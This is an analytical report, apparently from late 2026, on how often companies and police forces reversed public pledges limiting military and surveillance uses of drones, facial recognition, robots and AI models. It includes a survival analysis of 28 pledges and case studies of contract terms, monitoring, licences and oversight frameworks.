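Google also had reason to fear the government. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Turner warned colleagues that Google was exposed through its antitrust cases and its many government contracts. Google had faced no comparable penalty for saying no in 2018. But it publicly cited pride and national security, not coercion, and its employees had been losing influence for some time. Nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, TIME reported, well before the Pentagon threatened any AI lab. Google continued such work and deleted its weapons ban the next year.

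OpenAI's experience suggests that pressure could still have some effect in 2026. After it signed its own Pentagon agreement, employees protested, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Within days, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon and obtained stronger wording on surveillance. It faced the same government and competitors as Google, but its critics included customers, and its deal attracted much more attention.

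Military work had also become more valuable to Google. The company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme in 2022, and by March 2026 it was supplying Gemini to a Pentagon workforce of three million. Refusing the classified agreement could have put that relationship at risk, whereas giving up Maven had cost a few million dollars. Too much changed between 2018 and 2026 to say how much each factor contributed. The growth in G is the simplest explanation, and it would have made Google harder for employees to sway even if they had been as well organised as before.

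### The drone swarm contest

Google did withdraw from one military project in 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. The contest's later stages included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

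Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the ethics review. If a lack of resourcing was the real reason, the review may have made no difference. But several employees who had worked on the proposal were disappointed, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprinted Bloomberg's longer report. Their disappointment suggests that the team had been willing and able to continue.

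If the review was decisive, circumstances helped it. The reviewers had a specific project to assess, and its connection to weapons was obvious. They considered it before Google had signed a contract, so Google only had to notify the organisers to withdraw. It gave up a chance at a share of the prize, not an existing business. Google had also entered the contest voluntarily, withdrew two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, and could give an excuse that offended nobody.

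Employee protest does not seem to have played a part, since the public heard of the withdrawal only in late April. A written ban did not play a part either, because Google had deleted its own a year earlier. The reviewers were apparently stricter than Anthropic, which still had a red line on autonomous weapons. Anthropic entered the same contest and judged that its proposal did not cross that line, though the Pentagon did not select it.

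### Which powers mattered

The drone swarm review came closest to a veto, and it is the only check described here that stopped a project before the public knew about it. A company could give an outside board the same power. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* points out that Meta's Oversight Board already makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But Meta loses far less when it is overruled on a post than Axon would have lost if it had been overruled on a new weapon. A board with a veto would also need protection from the company that created it. Google shut down an outside AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of objections to some of its members.

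Axon's advisers could leave more easily because they had other careers, but their independence did not make Axon listen to them while they stayed. A right to publish the board's vote and reasons immediately would have been more useful before the announcement than after it, because Smith would have had to present the drone to a public that already knew his own advisers opposed it. Axon had agreed to a report, but the agreement set no deadline that would have stopped Smith from announcing the drone first.

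More people can threaten to leave, because employees need nobody's permission to resign. The threat worked at Axon, where most of a small, prominent group left on the same day, and it contributed to the outcome of Maven. At Google in 2026, people left one at a time over several months, after the company had signed the deal. Turner's theory that one indispensable person could have stopped it has not been tested.

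Even a veto works only if the people who hold it know what they are judging. The drone swarm contest came with a description of what the software would do. Under Google's classified agreement, the Pentagon can use Gemini for any lawful purpose without first describing the use to Google, so the reviewers might never see a similar project.

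## How often pledges were reversed and how long they lasted

Across the four areas, 20 companies and police forces made at least 28 public promises to keep a technology from being used for a certain purpose. By 5 December 2026, they had reversed four of these promises and let two lapse. Fifteen remained in force with no documented breach. The other seven also remained in force, but whoever made them had narrowed them, or customers were using the technology in ways the promises ruled out.

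### What goes into the count

A promise counts if a company or police agency made it publicly and it rules out some future use of drones, facial recognition, robots or AI models. Conditional pauses count. So do lists of permitted uses, because they rule out everything else. Each signatory of a joint letter counts separately.

This rule leaves out Motorola's statement about body cameras, which describes only past conduct, and San Francisco's ban on killing by robot, which legislators imposed on the police. It also leaves out the terms DeepMind obtained when Google bought it, because Google agreed to them privately. Anthropic's promise to pause is the most debatable inclusion, because it concerned building powerful models at all, not a particular use of them.

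For pledges that still stand, the last column gives their age on 5 December 2026.

| Area | Promise | Made | Code | Changed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Axon: no face matching on body cameras | June 2019 | Lapsed | December 2025 | 6.4 |
| | IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition | June 2020 | Narrowed | By August 2023 | 3.2 |
| | Amazon: no police use of its face recognition | June 2020 | Narrowed | June 2020 | Under 0.1 |
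| | Microsoft: no sales to US police | June 2020 | Held | | 6.5 so far |
| | Edmonton police: no live use of NEC's software | Not established | Held | | |
| Police drones | Los Angeles police: no weapons | 2017 | Held | | About 9 so far |
| | Los Angeles police: a short list of uses | 2017 | Narrowed | 2025 | About 8 |
| | New York police: no weapons | 2018 | Held | | About 8 so far |
| | New York police: a short list of uses | 2018 | Narrowed | September 2023 | About 5 |
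| | Skydio: no weapons | July 2020 | Reversed | June 2026 | 5.9 |
| | BRINC: nothing designed to hurt or kill | By 2021 | Held | | About 5 so far |
| | Axon: a pause on the Taser drone | June 2022 | Lapsed | By July 2023 | 1.1 |
| | Axon: no lethal drones | Not established | Held | | |
| | New Orleans police: no weapons | February 2024 | Held | | 2.8 so far |
| Military robots | Boston Dynamics, Agility, ANYbotics, Clearpath and Open Robotics: no weapons (five promises) | October 2022 | Held | | 4.2 so far |
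| | Unitree: no weapons | October 2022 | Bypassed | Autumn 2023 | About 1 |
| AI labs | Google: four excluded uses, including weapons | June 2018 | Reversed | February 2025 | 6.7 |
| | Google DeepMind: no part in lethal autonomous weapons | 2018 | Held | | About 8 so far |
| | OpenAI: no military use | Not established | Reversed | January 2024 | |
| | Meta: no military use of Llama | Not established | Narrowed | November 2024 | |
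| | Anthropic: the bans in its usage policy | Not established | Narrowed | June 2024 | |
| | Anthropic: a pause if safeguards fall short | September 2023 | Reversed | February 2026 | 2.4 |
| | Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans, no autonomous warfare | Early 2024 | Held | | 2.7 so far |
| | OpenAI: three red lines for the Pentagon | February 2026 | Held | | 0.8 so far |

Of the pledges that were reversed, Google's, Axon's and Skydio's lasted longest. Google published its exclusions on 7 June 2018 and deleted them on 4 February 2025, 6.66 years later. Axon made its promise on 27 June 2019 and announced the Edmonton trial on 2 December 2025, 6.43 years later. Skydio posted its principles on 13 July 2020, and DroneXL dates the interview in which Adam Bry disowned the weapons pledge to 15 June 2026, 5.92 years later.

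The end dates are less certain than the arithmetic used to calculate how long each pledge lasted. Skydio's pledge had a shorter life, about 2.6 years, if it ended when the Army began its grenade experiments. Amazon narrowed its moratorium after sixteen days, but the public didn't find out for more than three and a half years.

### The reversal rate

| Area | Promises | Held | Narrowed | Bypassed | Lapsed | Reversed |
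|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Police drones | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Military robots | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI labs | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Companies reversed 4 of 28 pledges, or 14 per cent. Another two lapsed, bringing the share that ended to 21 per cent. If narrowed and bypassed pledges also count as failures, the total is 13 of 28, or 46 per cent.

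The right figure depends on what the reader wanted from the promise. The lowest suits someone who wants to know whether companies retract their words, and the highest suits someone who relied on the ordinary meaning of those words and expected, for example, that IBM would not build face matching for a government. The choice matters most for facial recognition, where no company has reversed its pledge but only one of the four pledges, Microsoft's, has survived intact.

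Two judgements could change the lowest figure. Excluding Anthropic's promise to pause would make it 3 of 27, or 11 per cent. If Alex Turner is right that Google's Pentagon contract violates the pledge DeepMind signed in 2018, it would be 5 of 28, or 18 per cent.

### Estimating how long a pledge lasts

The five dated pledges that ended lasted 4.5 years on average. That is a poor estimate of how long pledges last, because it ignores those that haven't ended. Google's pledge ended after 6.7 years. Microsoft's has lasted 6.5 years so far, which statisticians call a "censored" observation because the pledge's full lifespan is known only to be at least that long.

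Counting every standing pledge as a success would be just as wrong. OpenAI's red lines for the Pentagon are nine months old, so their survival doesn't show whether a pledge can last six years.

The Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958, includes each pledge for as long as it could be observed. For each age at which a pledge ended, the method calculates what share of the pledges still standing at that age lasted beyond it. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the estimated chance that a pledge lasts beyond that age.

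Of the 28 pledges, 23 have a usable start date. Here, a pledge has ended only if it was reversed or lapsed, so narrowed and bypassed pledges count as still standing.

| Age in years | Pledge that ended | Standing just before | Share that got past | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Axon, Taser drone | 22 | 21/22 | 95% |
| 2.4 | Anthropic, pause | 21 | 20/21 | 91% |
| 5.9 | Skydio | 11 | 10/11 | 83% |
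| 6.4 | Axon, face matching | 10 | 9/10 | 74% |
| 6.7 | Google | 6 | 5/6 | 62% |

The first row starts with 22 pledges because OpenAI's red lines are less than 1.1 years old. The number falls from 20 to 11 between 2.4 and 5.9 years. No pledge ended in that interval, but nine of the pledges included in the first two rows are younger than 5.9 years. IBM's, Amazon's and Microsoft's pledges are also too young to be included in the last row. Some start dates are known only to the year, but moving them within that year would not change any row.

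An estimated 62 per cent of pledges last longer than 6.7 years. The median lifespan cannot yet be estimated, because the estimated share of pledges still in force never falls to 50 per cent.

The picture is worse if the clock stops at the first documented weakening of any kind. Skydio's pledge then fails at 2.6 years. Anthropic's promise to pause fails at 1.1, with the footnote about rivals. The estimate for 6.7 years becomes

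22/23 × 18/21 × 17/18 × 14/15 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 0.44

so fewer than half of the pledges would get that far unweakened. At four years the two versions give 91 and 72 per cent.

Both calculations exclude OpenAI's ban on military use because its start date is uncertain. OpenAI released its first commercial product in June 2020, so the ban was probably no more than about three and a half years old when the company deleted it. Including it would lower the 62 per cent to about 59, so leaving it out makes pledges look slightly more durable.

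### Why the estimate is fragile

Only five pledges have ended, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the estimate of 62 per cent. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of roughly 33 to 91 per cent. That range is too narrow because the formula treats the pledges as independent, and many of them aren't. Six robot makers signed the same letter on the same day, and six organisations (Axon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the police of New York and Los Angeles) made half of the 28 promises. Counting each organisation once, 5 of 20 have ended at least one pledge, and 11 of 20 have ended one, weakened one or had customers bypass one.

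Four of the five dated endings fell between February 2025 and June 2026, and one of those pledges was less than three years old. This makes age a less likely explanation for the endings than a sharp rise in demand from armies and police, which came when several well-known pledges from 2018 to 2020 happened to be about six years old. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that newer pledges will face the same risks at each age as older ones did. But if demand drives the endings, the robot makers' 2022 pledges will face in their fifth year pressures that Google's did not face until its seventh.

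Uneven reporting also distorts the count. Deleting a ban is more likely to make the news than quietly turning down an order, which usually goes unreported, so any collection built from news reports will contain too many failures. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is an extreme example. It lists only AI companies' broken promises and inconsistent statements, so it is useful for finding cases but can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Undetected breaches have the opposite effect, making the count of failures too low, and Amazon's long-unnoticed narrowing of its pledge suggests that they may not be rare.

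The hardest problem is that many pledges have never been tested by a customer who wanted what they ruled out. No army is known to have pressed Agility or ANYbotics for an armed robot. Among the 15 pledges that have held, Anthropic's two red lines are the clearest case of a company refusing a customer who wanted what it had ruled out. It would be more useful to know how often companies keep their pledges when they receive such a request, but the public often learns of a customer's interest only because the company broke its pledge. A failure rate calculated from known requests would therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

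Classifying a pledge as "held" also doesn't show whether it prevented the harm people feared. Dario Amodei said that any use of Claude in the strike on the Iranian school "doesn't even violate our red lines". In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the researcher Sabina Nong objects that the red lines cover types of use, not outcomes. On her reading, a fatal mistake by Claude might not break the pledge.

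### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of whether AI companies keep their promises, though it covers promises to take certain actions rather than "we will never" pledges. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and Apple joined in July 2024. The study scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on those commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

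Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments are vague. For instance, one is to "protect children", but it doesn't specify from what or how.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had had only five months, came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent in one place, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

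These percentages are not comparable with the reversal rate because the two counts treat missing evidence in opposite ways. The White House commitments mostly ask companies to do something, and a company can prove that it tested a model by publishing the test. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a zero when they found no public evidence, which probably understates compliance because a company might have done the work in private. No document can prove that a company never sold its software to a police force, so a never-pledge counts as held unless someone finds evidence of a breach, and a count of held pledges probably overstates compliance.

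A company could earn a point in the study even if its conduct was inconsistent. Meta earned one for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Companies scored best, at 92 per cent, on labelling AI-generated sound and images. But half of the companies made no models that generate either, and mostly earned their points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. The same problem applies to "we will never" pledges, since a robot maker can easily keep its no-weapons pledge if no army has ever approached it.

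The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. If so, part of their high score reflects what they would have done anyway. The same may be true of Boston Dynamics, whose ban on weapons predated the letter.

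Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such commitments:

- state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it
- fit each commitment to the company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that trains no models to guard their weights
- require public proof, for example a report after six months on what the company did for each commitment, including whether it changed anything

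The third would help most with never-pledges, though the report would have to cover refusals and exceptions as well as achievements.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a successor to the 2023 commitments, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Audits could supply some of the outside checking that the 2023 version lacked, but the agreement is too new for anyone to have scored it. Like the 2023 version, it is mainly a list of things to do.

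### Newer trackers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest current tracker. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The July edition added an indicator for military use, with a dated history of each company's defence work and its latest public position. The index has no reversal rate to compare with the 14 per cent, because the experts gave letter grades for whole fields of safety practice.

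The summary is harsher than the table. According to the summary, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all "reversed their earlier bans on military use". In the table, only Google's and OpenAI's bans are coded as reversed, while Anthropic's and Meta's are coded as narrowed, although the facts are nearly the same in both accounts. Whether two or four companies reversed their bans depends on whether a ban with an exception for the American military still counts as a ban.

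The index also reports that all four companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's promise is already in the table. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" its earlier commitment, and Meta has backslid. Nong told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had voided theirs entirely. Counting OpenAI's pledge as narrowed and the other two as reversed would raise the reversal rate to 6 of 31, or 19 per cent, and the broader failure rate to 16 of 31, just over half.

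Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This lack of neutrality matters more for the grades than for the dates, which readers can check against the sources the index cites.

A better tracker would start with the promises and follow all of them, whether or not they made the news. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) did this for a different kind of corporate policy, the rules under which 48 AI vendors invite outsiders to report security flaws. It drew on old versions of the policies from the Internet Archive and from the changelogs of the platforms that host them, and identified 205 separate changes related to AI. Searching old usage policies in the same way could supply the missing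 start dates for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It would also catch deletions that no reporter noticed, though not a promise that a company leaves on its website and breaks in secret.

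## Wording, contract terms and product design that made pledges last

For most of the 15 pledges that have held, no customer wanted what the company had ruled out, so their survival is weak evidence of good design. A better test is to compare a pledge that had a feature with one that lacked it, and ask whether the company that kept its word had less reason to break it. The table does this for seven features that a company or agency can choose for itself. The 28 pledges include no good pair for monitoring or outside verification, so some of the examples for those features come from elsewhere.

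| Feature | With it | Without it | Did less temptation explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely named use | Anthropic's two red lines: held | OpenAI's ban on all military use: reversed | No, Anthropic faced more pressure |
| Reason that does not expire | Google's weapons ban: reversed after 6.7 years | Axon's promise on face matching: lapsed after 6.4 years | There was little difference to explain |
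| Binding contract terms | Boston Dynamics: held | Unitree: bypassed within about a year | Probably |
| Capability left out | Axon's cameras: no known bypass by police | Skydio's drones: soldiers added grenades within three years | Probably not, as police wanted face matching |
| Monitoring | Microsoft's cloud: breach found, services cut | Claude on military systems: no known breach, but no way to see one | Unclear |
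| Outside verification | American nuclear operators: lower accident risk | American chemical makers: no faster progress than non-members | Partly |
| Slow amendment | Los Angeles police: list of drone uses lasted about 8 years | New York police: about 5 years | Probably not |

With one pair per feature, and the outcomes known before the pairs were chosen, these comparisons can suggest explanations but cannot prove them.

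### Precise words and lasting reasons

A pledge that names a precise use is harder to reinterpret and blocks fewer projects that nobody objects to. OpenAI's ban on all military use also covered defensive cybersecurity, which gave the company a respectable reason to revise it. The Pentagon had no such complaint about Anthropic's two red lines, because Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. Precision also made the red lines easier to keep, since Anthropic could still offer the department almost everything else. Anthropic faced a heavier penalty for keeping its word than any other company in the count, so weak pressure cannot explain why its red lines lasted. The precise wording and leaders who were willing to go to court probably both helped.

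But a narrow promise protects fewer people. IBM gave up only "general purpose" facial recognition, which left it free to build a face-matching system for one government.

A pledge is harder to justify dropping when the reason given for it cannot expire. Axon had based its promise on the software being inaccurate, so it could present its 2025 trial as the next step in the same policy. Google's weapons ban did not depend on a technical limitation, and Google had to delete it. Yet the ban lasted less than three months longer than Axon's promise. Demand from armies and police grew in both cases, and Google's lasting reason seems to have made its reversal more awkward without delaying it much.

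### Contracts and missing capabilities

A contract term binds the customer as well as the company, and neither can change it alone. Boston Dynamics' sales terms let it cut off a buyer who arms a robot, while Unitree's terms place few limits on military buyers. But no army is known to have tried to arm Boston Dynamics' Spot robot since the 2022 letter, so the terms may have had little to do with why the pledge has lasted.

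Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so the Pentagon could have ignored the two restrictions with little risk of discovery. Instead, it spent months trying to have them removed. A customer with lawyers apparently takes a written term seriously even when the seller cannot check compliance, though Unitree could not expect the same of an unknown buyer.

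The kind of contract matters too. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, explains that ordinary federal contracts follow a rulebook that sets standard clauses and dispute procedures. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside that rulebook, so their only safeguards are those the parties negotiate within federal law. A supplier that doesn't settle who decides whether a use is forbidden has no standard clause to fall back on. A company whose model reaches the military inside another contractor's product has different leverage, because it may not be a party to the government's contract.

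Leaving a capability out of a product protects a pledge mainly against customers, and even then not always. Soldiers could arm a Skydio drone with a 3D-printed part, because any drone that can lift a small load can drop one. No police force is reported to have added live face matching to an Axon camera on its own, although Axon said that police wanted the technology. But the omission did not stop Axon itself, which brought in another company's software when it changed its mind. Omission also suits some products better than others, since a body camera works well without face matching but a robot that cannot carry anything loses many legitimate buyers.

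### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Contract terms are of little use if the company doesn't notice when a customer breaks them. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but the company enforced that rule against part of the Israeli military in 2025 only after journalists had reported a breach.

The Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products in February 2025, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud platform, Azure, or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.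 Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that a military surveillance agency was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Reuters, in Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review and confirmed that its standard terms prohibited such use.

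Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the outcome on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. Because Microsoft also promises its customers privacy, the reviewers never opened the ministry's files and worked only from the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

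Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation, and helps defend Israel's networks. The summary leaves the September findings unchanged and lists five improvements, including a stricter review of national security contracts before signing and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported the end of the inquiry in June 2026.

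Critics thought Microsoft had disclosed too little. In May 2026, EFF and four other groups had asked the company to publish its findings. Reports soon followed that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business, and EFF complained that the public had to guess whether the inquiry was the reason. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that the final report did not mention departures from the Israeli office and that nobody had examined what the stored data contained.

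In the spring review, the reviewers were checking a general worry about harm, while in the August review they had a named unit, a type of data and a data centre in the Netherlands to look for. Microsoft's billing and storage records were then informative, even though nobody opened the files. A supplier could routinely look for such patterns without reading anything private, for example by asking questions when a military customer's storage suddenly grows. OpenAI, which serves the Pentagon only through the cloud, could do this too, but Anthropic could not.

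Enforcement also lost Microsoft little revenue. One unit's subscriptions can hardly have mattered to a company of its size, and it kept the rest of the ministry's business. Meanwhile, protests by its employees had made inaction harder. The case is good evidence that detection matters, but it leaves open whether Microsoft would have acted against a customer it could not afford to lose.

### Responsible Care and promises without sanctions

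Microsoft could punish a customer, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme in which nobody punished anyone. The American chemical industry's trade association launched it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and while the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry was halving. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

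These were promises to do something, but they were as hard to enforce as most never-pledges. The codes required firms to reduce waste without specifying by how much. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

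King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical firms, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

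Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than other firms, relative to their branch of the industry. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and they caution against concluding that membership did harm. This second test was weak because it relied only on firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither test showed members improving faster. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions without doing better than non-members.

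King and Lenox think the programme partly served as a smokescreen. Outsiders could not distinguish firms that followed the codes from those that had adopted them only on paper, so both benefited from membership. They contrast this with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which an earlier study had credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry's own inspectors twice passed their assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The regulator does not fully explain the difference, because nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, which gave them less reason to cheat.

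King and Lenox hypothesise that such schemes need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The chemical industry moved some way towards this. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and started a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The harder part of holding a company to a never-pledge is finding out whether it has kept it. Robot makers don't have to disclose the orders they refuse, whereas chemical plants must by law disclose their emissions. Publishing proof of compliance, as Wang and colleagues propose, would help, as would an auditor with access to sales records and contracts. There is no sign that any of the 28 pledges came with such an audit.

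### Licences that carry restrictions

An AI licence with use restrictions is meant to bind everyone who later obtains the model, whereas a sales contract binds only the first buyer. The developer publishes the model on condition that nobody uses it for listed purposes, and anyone who shares it or builds a product with it must pass on these conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) promoted such licences as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable".

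Developers quickly adopted licences that restrict how their work can be used. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 collections of software and models carried such licences, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). A year and a half later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Fewer than 650,000 had any licence, and about 12 per cent of those licences restricted use. The researchers also ran a free website where developers could build a licence from a menu of clauses. Clauses on warfare and on injury or death were among the less popular, perhaps because few developers could imagine a text generator causing such harm.

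Licence restrictions on AI models rarely carry over to the software built on them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into the software that uses them. Only 0.4 per cent of the applications built on a model with an AI-specific licence kept that kind of licence, and most replaced it with one that allows nearly everything. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a narrower sample, put the figure at 4.2 per cent. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, restricts how it can be used, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence had dropped those restrictions.

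Both studies track how applications are labelled, not how they are used. An application with the wrong label may never be used for surveillance or weapons, and the original conditions may still legally bind its maker, but the next user has no way of knowing about those conditions. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that many developers treat models like any other free software and never read the terms, so most of these breaches are probably careless.

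A developer who wanted to enforce a licence would struggle to find serious violations. Existing tools can sometimes detect that a program contains a certain model, but not how the program's owner uses it, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Henderson and Lemley observed in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that AI companies had not yet tried to enforce their restrictions, and they questioned how enforceable such terms would be.

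Some developers also undermine their list of forbidden uses by publishing it alongside an ordinary open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the two are incompatible. Apache 2.0, one of the most common of these licences, grants rights so broad and unconditional that it legally rules out limits on use.

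A restrictive licence may still deter a large company or a government that checks licence terms, as Meta's ban probably deterred the Pentagon, but it gives little protection against anyone else.

### Slower amendments and Turner's framework

A company can also make its pledge harder to change. Police in Los Angeles and New York are fairly comparable, since both wanted to send drones to more kinds of calls. In Los Angeles, a civilian board had to vote on each expansion, and the list of permitted calls lasted about three years longer than New York's. The cities differ in many ways, but the vote probably delayed the change.

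Alex Turner combined several of these features in the framework he wrote before leaving Google DeepMind. He has since published a version that any AI supplier could adopt, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Under its two red lines, the company's AI may not help to select and attack targets unless a person exercises real control over each attack, and it may not turn bulk data into profiles of people nobody had a specific reason to investigate.

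The definitions close gaps that weakened other pledges. "Force" includes pain and incapacitation, so a Taser drone would count. "Bulk data" includes data an agency has bought, which OpenAI's first surveillance clause did not cover. A system that recommends targets faster than anyone can judge them breaks the first red line, even if an officer approves every target.

Turner also ties what a customer may do to what the company can see.

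| Where the model runs | What the customer may use it for | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's cloud | Any use that respects the red lines | Monitor use and suspend service within 72 hours |
| The customer's site, with a connection to the company | The same | The same |
| The customer's site, cut off from outside networks | Only tasks far from targeting and surveillance, such as translation | Supply a specialised model with other abilities removed, under a licence that expires after 12 months |

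The last row would have ruled out the arrangement Anthropic accepted, in which a general model ran where the company could not monitor it. Turner admits that a customer with a copy of a specialised model might restore the missing abilities. He asks only that doing so not be worthwhile, given that the customer could get a general model elsewhere.

Managers could overrule the framework's review body on contracts, but nobody could weaken the monitoring system without the body's approval. If a project went ahead against the body's advice, employees assigned to it could refuse to work on it.

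Managers could abolish the body only after giving all AI employees 30 days' notice and telling them of any unresolved findings. Cutting its budget or leaving seats empty would require the same notice. Turner designed these rules so that nobody could dismantle the body as quietly as Google had dropped its weapons ban. He also included provisions that he expected to bargain away, such as the body's right to take a dispute to the board of directors.

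The notice rule would warn employees that managers wanted to weaken oversight, but would not give them the power to stop the change. The notice goes only to employees, the body's findings are confidential, and the chief scientist appoints its members and can remove them. A firmer version would require the consent of outside trustees whom management could not replace, but few chief executives would agree to that. Turner argues that the milder version is in their own interest, because a record of careful checks would help a supplier defend itself in a lawsuit like the one over abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. An American appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor in that case in 2026.

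No company is known to have adopted the framework. A company that adopted it in early 2026 would have had to reject "any lawful use" as a sufficient standard, and would have risked the treatment Anthropic received.

### Whether strict terms only move the customer

Critics of strict terms object that a determined customer will go to another supplier, and the Israeli case supports them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that the unit seemed to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft cut it off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the move went ahead, Microsoft's decision ended only its own part in the surveillance.

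Refusals add up. If five companies sell a comparable product, the first four to refuse change little, and each can truthfully say that its own refusal is pointless, but the fifth leaves the customer without a supplier. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says this is why he wanted Google to refuse alongside Anthropic. Such a group is hard to hold together because, as King and Lenox point out, antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, so each member can leave with little penalty.

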